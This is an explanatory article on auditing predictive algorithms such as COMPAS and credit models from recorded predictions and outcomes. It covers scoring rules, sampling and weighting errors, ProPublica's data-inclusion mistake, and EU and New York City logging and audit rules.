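# Estimated and True Accuracy: Auditing Predictive Algorithms from Recorded Predictions and Outcomes

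## What an audit estimates and what it can get wrong

Predictive algorithms estimate how likely something is to happen in an individual case, such as a borrower repaying a loan or the police arresting a defendant again. Banks, hospitals and courts use them to help decide who gets a loan, a follow-up visit or release before trial. An audit checks how accurate an algorithm's predictions are and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Auditors can seldom inspect the program itself. They usually have a record of its inputs and predictions, which they later match to what happened. The figures they compute from that record are estimates, and can differ from the algorithm's true accuracy and fairness.

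In a simplified example, a lender's algorithm predicts "repay" or "default" for each of five applicants, and the lender grants all five loans regardless of the prediction.

| Date | Input | Group | Output | Outcome after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | income 31,000, one missed payment | A | repay | repaid |
| 3 March | income 54,000, no missed payments | B | repay | repaid |
| 4 March | income 22,000, three missed payments | A | default | repaid |
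| 6 March | income 40,000, two missed payments | B | repay | defaulted |
| 9 March | income 27,000, no missed payments | A | repay | repaid |

Three of the five predictions were correct, so the share correct is 60 percent. To calculate error rates, the auditor must first decide which outcome to call positive. If repayment is positive, the false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the algorithm expected to default. That rate is 33 percent in group A, which had three repayers, and zero in group B, which had one. The gap of 33 percentage points is therefore based on only four people. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the algorithm expected to repay. It is 100 percent in group B, which had one defaulter, and undefined in group A, where nobody defaulted.

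The log also omits the algorithm's estimated probabilities. The output column would show "repay" for both a 51 percent and a 99 percent chance of repayment.

### The parts of the calculation

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, formally defines each part of this exercise. A *prediction algorithm* A is a function that takes an input x (here, income and missed payments) and returns a probability for every possible outcome. The logged output is drawn from those probabilities, so an algorithm that gives "repay" a 70 percent chance would log "repay" about seven times in ten on the same input. An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same input also fits the definition, because it puts all the probability on that answer.

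The *data stream* is the time-ordered log of inputs and outputs. It does not include outcomes, which the auditor adds later using a *ground-truth function* F, the rule that assigns each recorded input the outcome used to judge the prediction. Defining this rule requires choices, such as whether to count defaults over one year or three, and whether a late payment counts as a default.

The last element is a *weighting* P, which gives each input a share of the total. Equal weights, a fifth for each row here, suit an auditor who cares equally about every case. An auditor who wanted to represent a population split evenly between the groups would give each of B's two rows a quarter and each of A's three rows a sixth, and the share correct would fall from 60 to 58 percent.

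### Scoring a probability

The share of predictions that are correct does not reflect how confident each prediction was. A *scoring rule* does, because it scores the predicted probability based on the outcome. The best known comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its common two-outcome form, the score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of the event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the algorithm gives repayment a probability of 0.8, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the borrower repays and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the borrower defaults.

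The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the algorithm gave to the outcome that occurred. Higher scores are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the borrower repays and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if not. This score is distinctively severe, because a forecast that gave zero probability to something that then happened scores minus infinity.

Scoring conventions differ enough to cause confusion. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and the successful forecast above scores 0.08. Kinney uses the negative of that sum, so the same forecast scores −0.08 and the best possible score is 0. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) also treats higher scores as better, but most recent work treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for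 estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

Brier worried that forecasters would shade their forecasts to get better scores. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if only the true probabilities get the best expected score. Say a borrower's true chance of repaying is 0.7. Under the two-outcome Brier score, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 has 0.25 and a forecast of 1 has 0.30, so exaggerating increases the expected penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecast of 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so a forecaster would do better by pretending to be certain. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

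A strictly proper score is still easy to misread. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a perfect model does not score zero. A forecaster who knows that an event's true chance is 0.5 still expects a penalty of 0.25; at a true chance of 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.09. Getting a probability wrong by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected penalty, whereas moving from cases with a true risk of 0.1 to cases with a true risk of 0.2 adds 0.07 with no loss of skill. Comparing Brier scores from different populations is therefore a poor way to tell which algorithm is better. Gneiting and Raftery likewise regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

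### True accuracy and estimated accuracy

With these parts in hand, Kinney defines accuracy as the weighted average score of the algorithm's real output probabilities:

Acc = Σ P(x) · s(A(x), F(x))

The sum runs over all inputs the algorithm received. For each one, the scoring rule s compares the probabilities A(x) with the outcome F(x), and P(x) is the weight. An auditor who has only the logged words cannot compute this, because A(x) is missing. Kinney therefore brings in an *estimation function*, a rule that turns the recorded outputs into estimated probabilities Â(x), and defines estimated accuracy by putting those in the place of the real ones:

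EstAcc = Σ P(x) · s(Â(x), F(x))

This replacement alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose the lender's server holds the probabilities of repayment that the algorithm actually assigned to the five applicants: 0.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. On Kinney's version of the Brier score, the algorithm's accuracy on these cases is −0.40. An auditor without access to the server treats every logged "repay" as a 90 percent chance of repaying and every "default" as a 10 percent chance. The estimated accuracy is then −0.66. Giving every applicant a 50 percent chance would score −0.50, so the algorithm appears less accurate than that crude forecast when it is actually more accurate.

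Kinney's fairness measure has the same structure. *Equal opportunity* is the condition that all groups have the same false negative rate. To measure how far an algorithm falls short of it, Kinney takes the people in each group whose actual outcome was positive, averages the probability of the negative prediction over them, and compares the two averages:

EqOpp = −| average of Â(x)(negative) over group 1's actual positives − the same average over group 2's |

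The averages use the weights P, rescaled to sum to one within each set of actual positives. Zero means perfect equality. Because the measure uses the absolute difference, it does not show which group is worse off. Kinney gives only this estimated form; the true version replaces Â(x) with A(x). In the loan log, the three members of group A who repaid had real default probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the one who repaid in group B. The true value is therefore −0.30. The auditor's assumed probabilities give −0.27, so the same guess that makes the algorithm look much less accurate also makes it look slightly fairer.

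### Four places where error can enter

Kinney uses "estimated" only for the algorithm's output probabilities. The formulas assume that the inputs in the log are the cases of interest, that F returns what really happened, and that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. In practice, an auditor estimates all three too.

An auditor usually wants to draw conclusions about a *target population*, such as next year's applicants or everyone a court will score, but has only a *sample of cases* that somebody happened to record. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give the example of using one month of arraignments to draw conclusions about a full year. Error rates computed from the month are exact for that month but only approximate for the year. Garcia Bourrée et al. (2025), in *P2NIA*, prove that the error in a fairness estimate can grow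 in direct proportion to the distance between the population the auditor tests on and the true one. They define this distance as the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any one set of cases. The theorem describes what can happen in bad cases, but they also found an effect in simulations of simpler ones.

*Recorded outcomes* often stand in for the outcome of interest. Court files record arrests, for example, but many offences never lead to one. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, show that fairness checks made against an error-prone substitute do not carry over to the outcome of interest. In their health-care example, the algorithm looked unfair until they modelled the errors in the recorded outcome. In other cases, the same correction may not make an algorithm look fairer.

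*Recorded groups* can also be missing or wrong. A clerk's guess at someone's race may differ from that person's own answer, and many companies never ask. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains that when labels are missing for some of the people assessed, an audit cannot establish who benefited, who was harmed, or whether an attempt to reduce a disparity worked. Overall accuracy is unaffected because calculating it doesn't require group labels.

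Together with the *output probabilities*, that makes four sources of error. Survey statisticians have long used a similar scheme called *total survey error*. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes how it distinguishes errors of measurement (a wrong value in a cell of the table), errors of representation (the wrong mix of rows), and errors in the analysis, which users of the scheme often leave out. Wrong outcomes and group labels are errors of measurement, and an unrepresentative log is an error of representation. A bad guess at the output probabilities is an error in the analysis, which may be why it gets so little attention.

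### Chance error and systematic error

Errors from any of these sources can be random or systematic, and more data reduces only the random kind. Suppose an auditor draws 100 predictions at random and finds 90 correct. Another 100 might have given 87 or 92. The *standard error* is the typical distance of such an estimate from its average over repeated samples. For a proportion, it is approximately √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an approximate 95 percent *confidence interval* of 84 to 96 percent. The 95 percent means that if the auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

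An estimated gap in accuracy between two groups is less certain than the estimate for either group. If 90 of 100 predictions are correct in one group and 80 of 100 in another, the standard errors are 3 and 4 points, and the standard error of the difference is 5. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from about 0 to 20 points. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) bases its standard intervals for gaps on the same large-sample reasoning.

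*Statistical bias* is the difference between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. It does not mean unfairness here. If an algorithm is right 82 percent of the time, and staff delete half of the wrong predictions from the log because customers complained about them, only 9 wrong predictions remain for every 82 correct ones. Samples from the log will then average about 90 percent correct, a statistical bias of 8 points. With 100 records, the interval of 84 to 96 percent already excludes the true 82 percent. With a million records, the interval still excludes it, and extends less than a tenth of a point either side of about 90 percent. The standard error does not reveal the bias, because it measures only the scatter between samples from the same faulty log.

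### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

The best-known audit from records concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that Northpointe sold to US courts. The news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only those scored before trial and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above, which Northpointe labelled "medium" or "high", as predictions of reoffending. It calculated error rates from the 7,214 people with two full years of records. The data have flaws, including a processing error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified.

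ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, claimed that COMPAS made opposite kinds of mistakes for Black and white defendants. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS put 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) in the higher-risk group, against 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Among people who reoffended, it rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants low risk. After adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

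Northpointe answered that the score was equally predictive for both groups. Of the people it placed at higher risk, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants went on to a new arrest. An official reading a score does not yet know who will reoffend, so on this view the official needs to know how far to trust a given score, and that was about the same for both groups. The company attributed the difference in error rates to the groups' different distributions of scores. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, issued under Northpointe's later name, adds that ProPublica misspecified its regression models and misdefined some of its terms. Northpointe also complained that merging "medium" with "high" inflated the false positives. ProPublica replied that counting only "high" scores made the disparity larger, about three to one.

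Both sets of percentages are correct and come from the same table of counts. ProPublica divided by the number of people who did or did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided by the number who received a given prediction. When groups reoffend at different rates (51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants had a new arrest), they can easily have similar error rates by one calculation and different rates by the other. Berk and colleagues show this with invented parole figures in which the false positive and false negative rates are 40 percent for both women and men. Because more of the men fail on parole, a prediction of failure is wrong for 40 percent of the women who receive it but only 25 percent of the men. More records from Broward County could not settle which calculation is the right test of fairness.

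All four sources of error are present in these data. The cases are pretrial defendants from one county, the outcome is a new arrest, and race is as recorded by the sheriff's office. COMPAS outputs a score from 1 to 10 rather than a probability, so to apply the formulas above, Kinney converts each score into a probability, treating a 3 as a 30 percent chance of reoffending. This gives a Brier score of −0.459 and a logarithmic score of −0.740, compared with −0.500 and −0.693 for a constant forecast of 50 percent. COMPAS therefore does better than the constant forecast on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score, even though both rules are strictly proper, and the conversion may explain some of this result.

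Kinney's equal-opportunity figure is −0.145. His positive class is people who do *not* reoffend, so his false negative rate corresponds to ProPublica's false positive rate. He estimates it at 44 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for everyone else. ProPublica's counts, regrouped the same way, give 45 and 22 percent, a gap of 23 points rather than Kinney's 14.5. The records are nearly identical, but ProPublica counted people above a cut-off, while Kinney averaged estimated probabilities.

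## Obtaining records that represent the system in use

The fields in a log determine what an auditor can compute. ProPublica could test a higher cut-off for COMPAS because the Broward County records included each defendant's score. If the county had kept only the labels "higher risk" and "lower risk", ProPublica could not have done this. The cases in the log also matter, because they determine whom the results describe.

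### What a usable log holds

The loan log in the previous section had only a date, an input, a group and an output. A fuller record of one application would have eight fields.

| Field | Example | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | income 31,000, one missed payment | re-run the model on the case |
| Raw score | 0.8 chance of repayment | calculate a Brier score directly, or try another threshold |
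| Decision | predicted "repay", officer granted the loan | calculate approval rates, or see where staff overruled the algorithm |
| Threshold | "repay" at 0.5 or above | confirm that the prediction followed from the score |
| Model version | 2.3 | separate an old model's errors from its replacement's |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42 | work out when the outcome is due, or detect a change |
| Case identifier | application 10457 | match the prediction to its outcome, or spot duplicates |
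| Group | A | calculate any gap between groups |

If the threshold is missing but the log holds scores and predictions, the auditor can usually find it easily by looking for the score at which the prediction changes from "default" to "repay". A missing model version is a more serious problem. If a lender replaced a model that was 70 percent accurate with one that is 90 percent accurate halfway through the logged period, accuracy over the whole log would be about 80 percent. That figure is wrong for both models, and the lender will use only the new one for next year's applicants.

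Logs also tend to leave out what people did with the output. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends recording users' changes alongside inputs, outputs and timestamps. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of system events are inadequate for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many serious failures come from how staff delegate to a system or oversee it. In the loan example, an auditor with only the algorithm's output could not tell whether a borrower who defaulted got the loan on the algorithm's advice or against it.

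Raw scores can also reduce the number of cases an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits that examine cases in sequence and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Fuller access to the outputs substantially reduced the number of cases needed for some tasks but not all. However, a test based on scores is only a proxy for a test of the decisions themselves. The audits often ended without a conclusion when the true gap was close to the permitted limit.

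Outside auditors may get much less than these eight fields. *Access Denied* (2025), which compared the reliability of audits under different levels of data access, concludes that independent auditors still struggle to get the data they need for even basic comparisons between groups. As a compromise, the company can release only totals, with random noise added to protect individuals. These totals can support a fairness audit, but they leave out detail. An auditor who wants to try a different threshold or regroup the cases may have to ask the company again.

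### Who draws the sample

A confidence interval accounts for chance in a random sample, but not for bias in how someone chose the cases. Suppose a lender handled 10,000 applications, and an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no wrong predictions. The auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. If the lender had picked the 300 files instead, perhaps because they were the easiest to export, finding no errors in them would put no useful limit on errors among the other 9,700.

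The auditor therefore needs to know the rule that selected cases for the sample, and ideally should set it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a strict way to do this. Before the first case arrives, the auditor selects a random subset of the coming cases and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which hides the selection until the auditor reveals it with the results and prevents the auditor from changing it. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the large-sample approximation used earlier, then gives a valid bound on the error rate in actual use. The method works only if someone can establish the right answer for each sampled case afterwards.

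A random draw also has to start from a complete list of cases, called a *sampling frame*, because cases missing from the list can't be selected. ProPublica asked for the records of everyone scored in Broward County over two years, which left little room for anyone else to choose which cases it received. A lender's auditor could look for missing cases by comparing the number of records in the log with the number of applications in the lender's accounts, by region and month. Cases that the developer used to train or update the model need to be marked, since a model is usually more accurate on those cases.

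### Reweighting an uneven log

If that comparison shows the log covers some regions better than others, the auditor can often correct for it. Suppose the lender received 1,000 applications from each of two regions, North and South, but its log holds a random 80 percent of the North cases and a random 20 percent of the South cases. The algorithm is right more often in North.

| | North | South | Both regions |
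|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Records in the log | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct predictions in the log | 720 | 140 | 860 |
| Share correct, unweighted | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Weight of each record | 1.25 | 5 | |
| Correct predictions, weighted | 900 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Share correct, weighted | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Each record's weight is one divided by its chance of being in the log, so a record from South represents five applications and a record from North represents one and a quarter. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights, 2,000, gives the weighting P in Kinney's formulas. The correction moves the estimate from 86 percent to the true 80 percent. It also makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 records from South now carry half the total weight. If the log is a sample from a larger flow of similar applications, the standard error rises from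 about 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

The same weights apply to error rates. The weighted false negative rate is the total weight of the false negatives divided by the total weight of all actual positives. Wadekar and Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested this approach where they knew the right answer, by treating 116,761 respondents to a US drug-use survey as an entire population. They drew 500 samples of 10,000 people, each containing about 25 percent of the oldest age group but only 6 percent of the youngest. They trained models on four fifths of each sample to predict who had used illicit drugs in the past year, the positive outcome, and measured errors on the rest.

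For a logistic regression model, the true false negative rate averaged 52.3 percent, the unweighted estimate 57.4 percent and the weighted estimate 52.2 percent. The unweighted estimate of the false positive rate was too low, at 6.0 percent against a true 8.6 percent, and weighting corrected this too. The correction was less complete for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Its true false negative rate was 54.0 percent, the unweighted estimate 60.1 percent and the weighted estimate 55.6 percent. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Weighting moved the estimate of this area closer to the true value for logistic regression but slightly further from it for the random forest.

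Weighting changes an estimate more when the weights are more unequal. When Wadekar and Reiter applied the drug survey's own published weights to one year of its data, the estimated false negative rate rose from 29 to 37 percent. In a mental-health survey whose weights varied about half as much, the rate changed by only one percentage point.

Weighting has limits that more records will not remove. If the log held no records from South, no weight could make it represent South. If South's 200 records came only from branches with experienced staff, giving each a weight of five would increase the influence of that unrepresentative sample. Correcting for unobserved outcomes requires further assumptions.

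Even a correct estimate for this year's applicants may not hold for next year's. In the example, a regulator that required 75 percent accuracy would pass the algorithm at 80 percent. If accuracy within each region stayed the same, the algorithm would still pass until South supplied more than three quarters of the applications. *When Can We Trust Fairness Audits?* (Liu, Cao and Shen, 2026) studies this kind of boundary for fairness. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) describes that work as examining which population shifts leave an outside audit's conclusions consistent with those in deployment. Its own analysis of census data kept the records and predictions fixed and changed only the population weights, and the reported change in disparity depended on the weights chosen. An auditor who reports a gap should therefore name the population it describes and explain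 how they weighted the cases to match it.

### Recorded outputs and re-run outputs

An auditor with access to the model can use the logged predictions or rerun the model on the logged inputs. The logged predictions are the ones that affected people, and they reflect the model version, software and data-entry errors at the time. Rerunning the model can provide scores that nobody saved. If the model's output varies for the same input, repeated runs also show how often it gives each output, whereas the log usually has only one per case. But to rerun the model, the auditor has to reproduce the old conditions, including the inputs as they were before anyone corrected them.

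If even the model is unavailable, an auditor can try to rebuild it. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an early warning system at Centennial College in Canada from the college's training data and design specifications. Auditing a replica can reveal problems in the design, but the replica's error rates apply to the real system only to the extent that the two make the same predictions.

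The same model can also give different answers on different machines, because hardware and software settings determine how computers round numbers. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured how much this affects fairness audits. The study kept the model, records, threshold and audit code the same and changed only how the computer ran the model. The records came from four public datasets covering income, employment, mortgage applications and hospital readmissions, and the machines used chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. The study tested three conventional models (logistic regression, a small neural network and a set of decision trees) and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, that classified each person from a written description.

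With standard 32-bit arithmetic, the smaller language model made the same 204,204 decisions on three different processors as it did with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A common faster setting, which rounds the numbers going into each multiplication to about three digits, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. Companies often switch to 8-bit numbers to save money, and one such configuration changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8 percent. That configuration also altered the model's stored weights and the software, so rounding during the calculation was not the only possible cause.

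Zhang and Chu then checked whether the audit verdicts differed. An audit passed if the gap between groups was no more than 5 percentage points. The smaller language model, logistic regression and the neural network had 60 verdicts in total. In 17 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval included the 5-point limit, so sampling error made the verdict uncertain. The low-precision configurations reversed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. Changing only the arithmetic reversed none of the 60.

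This is reassuring for auditors who re-run a model on different equipment, though Zhang and Chu made the split after seeing the results. The 17 verdicts closest to the limit also include all six that flipped, so closeness alone might explain the pattern. The result was similar for the larger language model, for which they fixed the rule in advance. Of its verdicts, 2 of the 5 open ones flipped and none of the other 15 did. However, at a different threshold, an 8-bit configuration flipped a verdict on the smaller language model even though the interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, was entirely above the limit.

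One of the flipped verdicts would be easy to misread. On the employment data, the larger model failed with a gap of 5.7 points between men and women, and the 8-bit version passed with a gap of 4.2. But the 8-bit version also selected 54 percent of people instead of 45 percent. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version had a gap of 5.4 points and also failed.

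Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor choose the permitted settings before scoring anyone. The record of a re-run should include the numerical precision, the software versions and how the computer grouped cases for processing. This standard is demanding, and Zhang and Chu acknowledge that none of their own runs fully met it. If the log holds predictions, the auditor can do a simpler check by re-running a few thousand cases and counting how often the new prediction matches the recorded one. Frequent mismatches suggest a different model version, altered inputs or different settings, and in that case the recorded predictions are better evidence of how the system treated people.

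### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and support monitoring. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as police face recognition. These include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article does not expressly require the logs of credit or hiring systems to include scores, thresholds or groups.

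These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally subject to the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

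Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to keep its logs for at least six months, according to Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*. In the loan example, the outcome arrives after a year, so a lender that kept its logs for only the minimum period would have deleted the prediction before anyone could check it.

Article 72 separately requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, following a written plan. It is outside the postponed sections, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Union also dropped a plan for a mandatory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

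The July regulation made it easier to obtain one of the missing fields. Its new Article 4a lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must not pass the data to other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on the company's own figures for each group.

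New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since 5 July 2023. Langley (2026) explains in *NYC Local Law 144* that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least 10 business days in advance. Employment bias audits typically report selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Auditors can calculate these figures from decisions and group labels without knowing how well anyone did the job, so the figures do not measure accuracy or error rates.

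In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city agency has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

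## Matching each prediction to its outcome

Even a complete and representative log contains only predictions. To judge them, the auditor has to find out what happened in each case, often from another organisation's records, and decide which event counts as the outcome of each prediction. A mistake at this stage inflated the reoffending rate in ProPublica's COMPAS data by about a quarter, and apparently nobody pointed it out for three years.

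### From events to trials

Records often arrive as a chronological list of events. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example based on COMPAS, with defendants from two groups.

| Date | Event | Defendant | Group | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2013 | screening | 0 | A | high |
| 2 January 2013 | screening | 1 | B | low |
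| 3 January 2013 | new offence | 1 | | |
| 3 January 2013 | screening | 2 | B | high |

An auditor can turn a list like this into predictions with outcomes in five steps:

1. Choose the unit that the audit will count, such as a person, a hospital visit or a single alert.
2. Group all the events that belong to the same unit. Each group is one *trial*.
3. Fix a follow-up window, which is the time after a prediction within which an event counts as its outcome.
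4. Exclude every trial that the outcome records do not cover for the full window, whatever happened in it.
5. Join each remaining prediction to its outcome, which is positive if the event happened within the window and negative if it did not.

Baumeister and colleagues treat two events as dependent if they have the same defendant number. The four events above then form three trials, and the new offence belongs to the same trial as defendant 1's low score. They also assume that what happens to one defendant does not affect another, so the trials are independent.

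The standard errors given earlier assume that predictions are independent. Suppose a hospital algorithm makes 93 predictions for each of 1,000 patients, and 90 percent of the predictions are correct. If the auditor treats all 93,000 as independent, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points. But if the algorithm is always right about some patients and always wrong about the rest, the auditor has only 1,000 independent observations, and the standard error is 0.9 points. Real data will usually fall in between. Resampling whole patients, rather than single predictions, gives an interval that accounts for the correlation between a patient's predictions.

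The auditor also needs a rule for units with several predictions. In the COMPAS data, 688 of 11,757 people had more than one screening date, and ProPublica seems to have picked one date for each person. Baumeister and colleagues count a defendant as high risk if any screening gave a high score. Someone with a low score in January and a high one in June could therefore count as low risk in one audit and high risk in another.

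The window should match what the algorithm is supposed to predict. Northpointe's user guide described the COMPAS score as a prediction of a new offence within two years, so ProPublica used two years, and Baumeister and colleagues used 730 days.

Predictions are easy to match to outcomes when both sets of records share a case number. ProPublica had to match people by name and date of birth, and it found errors in 15 of the 400 cases it checked at random (3.75 percent). It also had only Florida records, so a defendant who was later arrested in another state could look like someone who had not been arrested again.

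### The 998 extra people in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people screened by 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein plotted the screening dates in ProPublica's two-year file and found 998 people screened after 1 April 2014, all of whom had a new arrest.

The cause was ProPublica's inclusion rule, which kept people who had either been observed for two years or reoffended within two years. Only the second condition could apply to people screened after the cut-off, so the rule removed everyone in that period who had no new arrest. The rearrest rate in the file is between 35 and 38 percent for each quarter up to March 2014, and 99 or 100 percent after that. Northpointe used the same data in its reply to ProPublica and also missed the mistake.

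Without the 998 people, the file shrinks from 7,214 to 6,216, and the two-year rearrest rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

| | Lower-risk score | Higher-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, correctly included | 841 | 1,412 |
| New arrest, included by mistake | 375 | 623 |

These counts are enough to recalculate the usual measures, with a new arrest as the positive outcome.

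| Measure | With the 998 | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of higher-risk people with a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Share of lower-risk people with no new arrest (negative predictive value) | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share correct | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate uses only people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect that group. The false negative rate uses only people with a new arrest. It barely changed because the extra people had almost the same scores as the others. Of the extra people, 62 percent had a higher-risk score, compared with 63 percent of those correctly included. That similarity was partly luck. Someone screened in December 2014 could enter the file only by being arrested within about 16 months, so the extra people had less time to reoffend.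 If quick reoffenders had tended to get higher scores, the false negative rate would have been too low.

The predictive values combine people with and without a new arrest, so adding 998 people to one of those groups changed both values. In the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, the correction does not change the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. But Northpointe's figures for equal predictive value fall from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, which widens the gap from about 4 points to 6.

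The mistake hardly affected overall accuracy for all defendants combined, as Barenstein notes, but his counts by race show larger changes. Correcting the mistake lowers the share of correct predictions from 63.8 to 62.4 percent for Black defendants and raises it from 67.0 to 68.9 percent for white defendants, so the gap doubles from about 3 points to 6.5. The two figures move in opposite directions because the correction removes reoffenders, whom COMPAS predicted more accurately than non-reoffenders among Black defendants but less accurately among white defendants.

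The corrected file still slightly over-represents people with a new arrest. ProPublica required people without a new arrest to have two years of follow-up outside jail or prison, but did not require this of people with one. Many of those screened in early 2014 were in custody for part of the period, so ProPublica dropped more of the people without a new arrest. Barenstein tried an earlier cut-off of 15 January 2014 to reduce this problem, and the rearrest rate was almost the same, at 36.3 percent.

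### Which figures survive which errors

The COMPAS mistake suggests a general test, which is to ask what affected a record's chance of being in the file, and then which measures depend on that chance.

| What the chance of inclusion depends on | Measures that stay correct on average | Measures that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the prediction or the outcome | all | none |
| The outcome only | false positive rate, false negative rate, area under the ROC curve | rate of the outcome, predictive values, share correct |
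| The prediction only | predictive values | rate of the outcome, false positive rate, false negative rate, share correct |
| Both | none, in general | all |

If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the records in each outcome class are still a random sample of that class, so any rate calculated within a class is right on average. The predictive values are wrong, but by a predictable amount. Among people with a higher-risk score, the odds of a new arrest in the file equal the true odds multiplied by the factor by which people with a new arrest are over-represented. ProPublica's file had 3,251 people with a new arrest when it should have had 2,253, a factor of 1.44. The correct odds are 1,412 to 1,282, or 1.10, and multiplying by 1.44 gives 1.59, the odds in the file. An auditor who knew only this factor could divide the file's odds by it and calculate the correct predictive value from the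 result.

The corrected counts can also illustrate the opposite case. If the county had lost a random half of the files with lower-risk scores, the positive predictive value would still be 52 percent and the negative predictive value 76 percent. But the false positive rate would rise from 32 to 49 percent and the false negative rate would fall from 37 to 23 percent, with no change in the algorithm.

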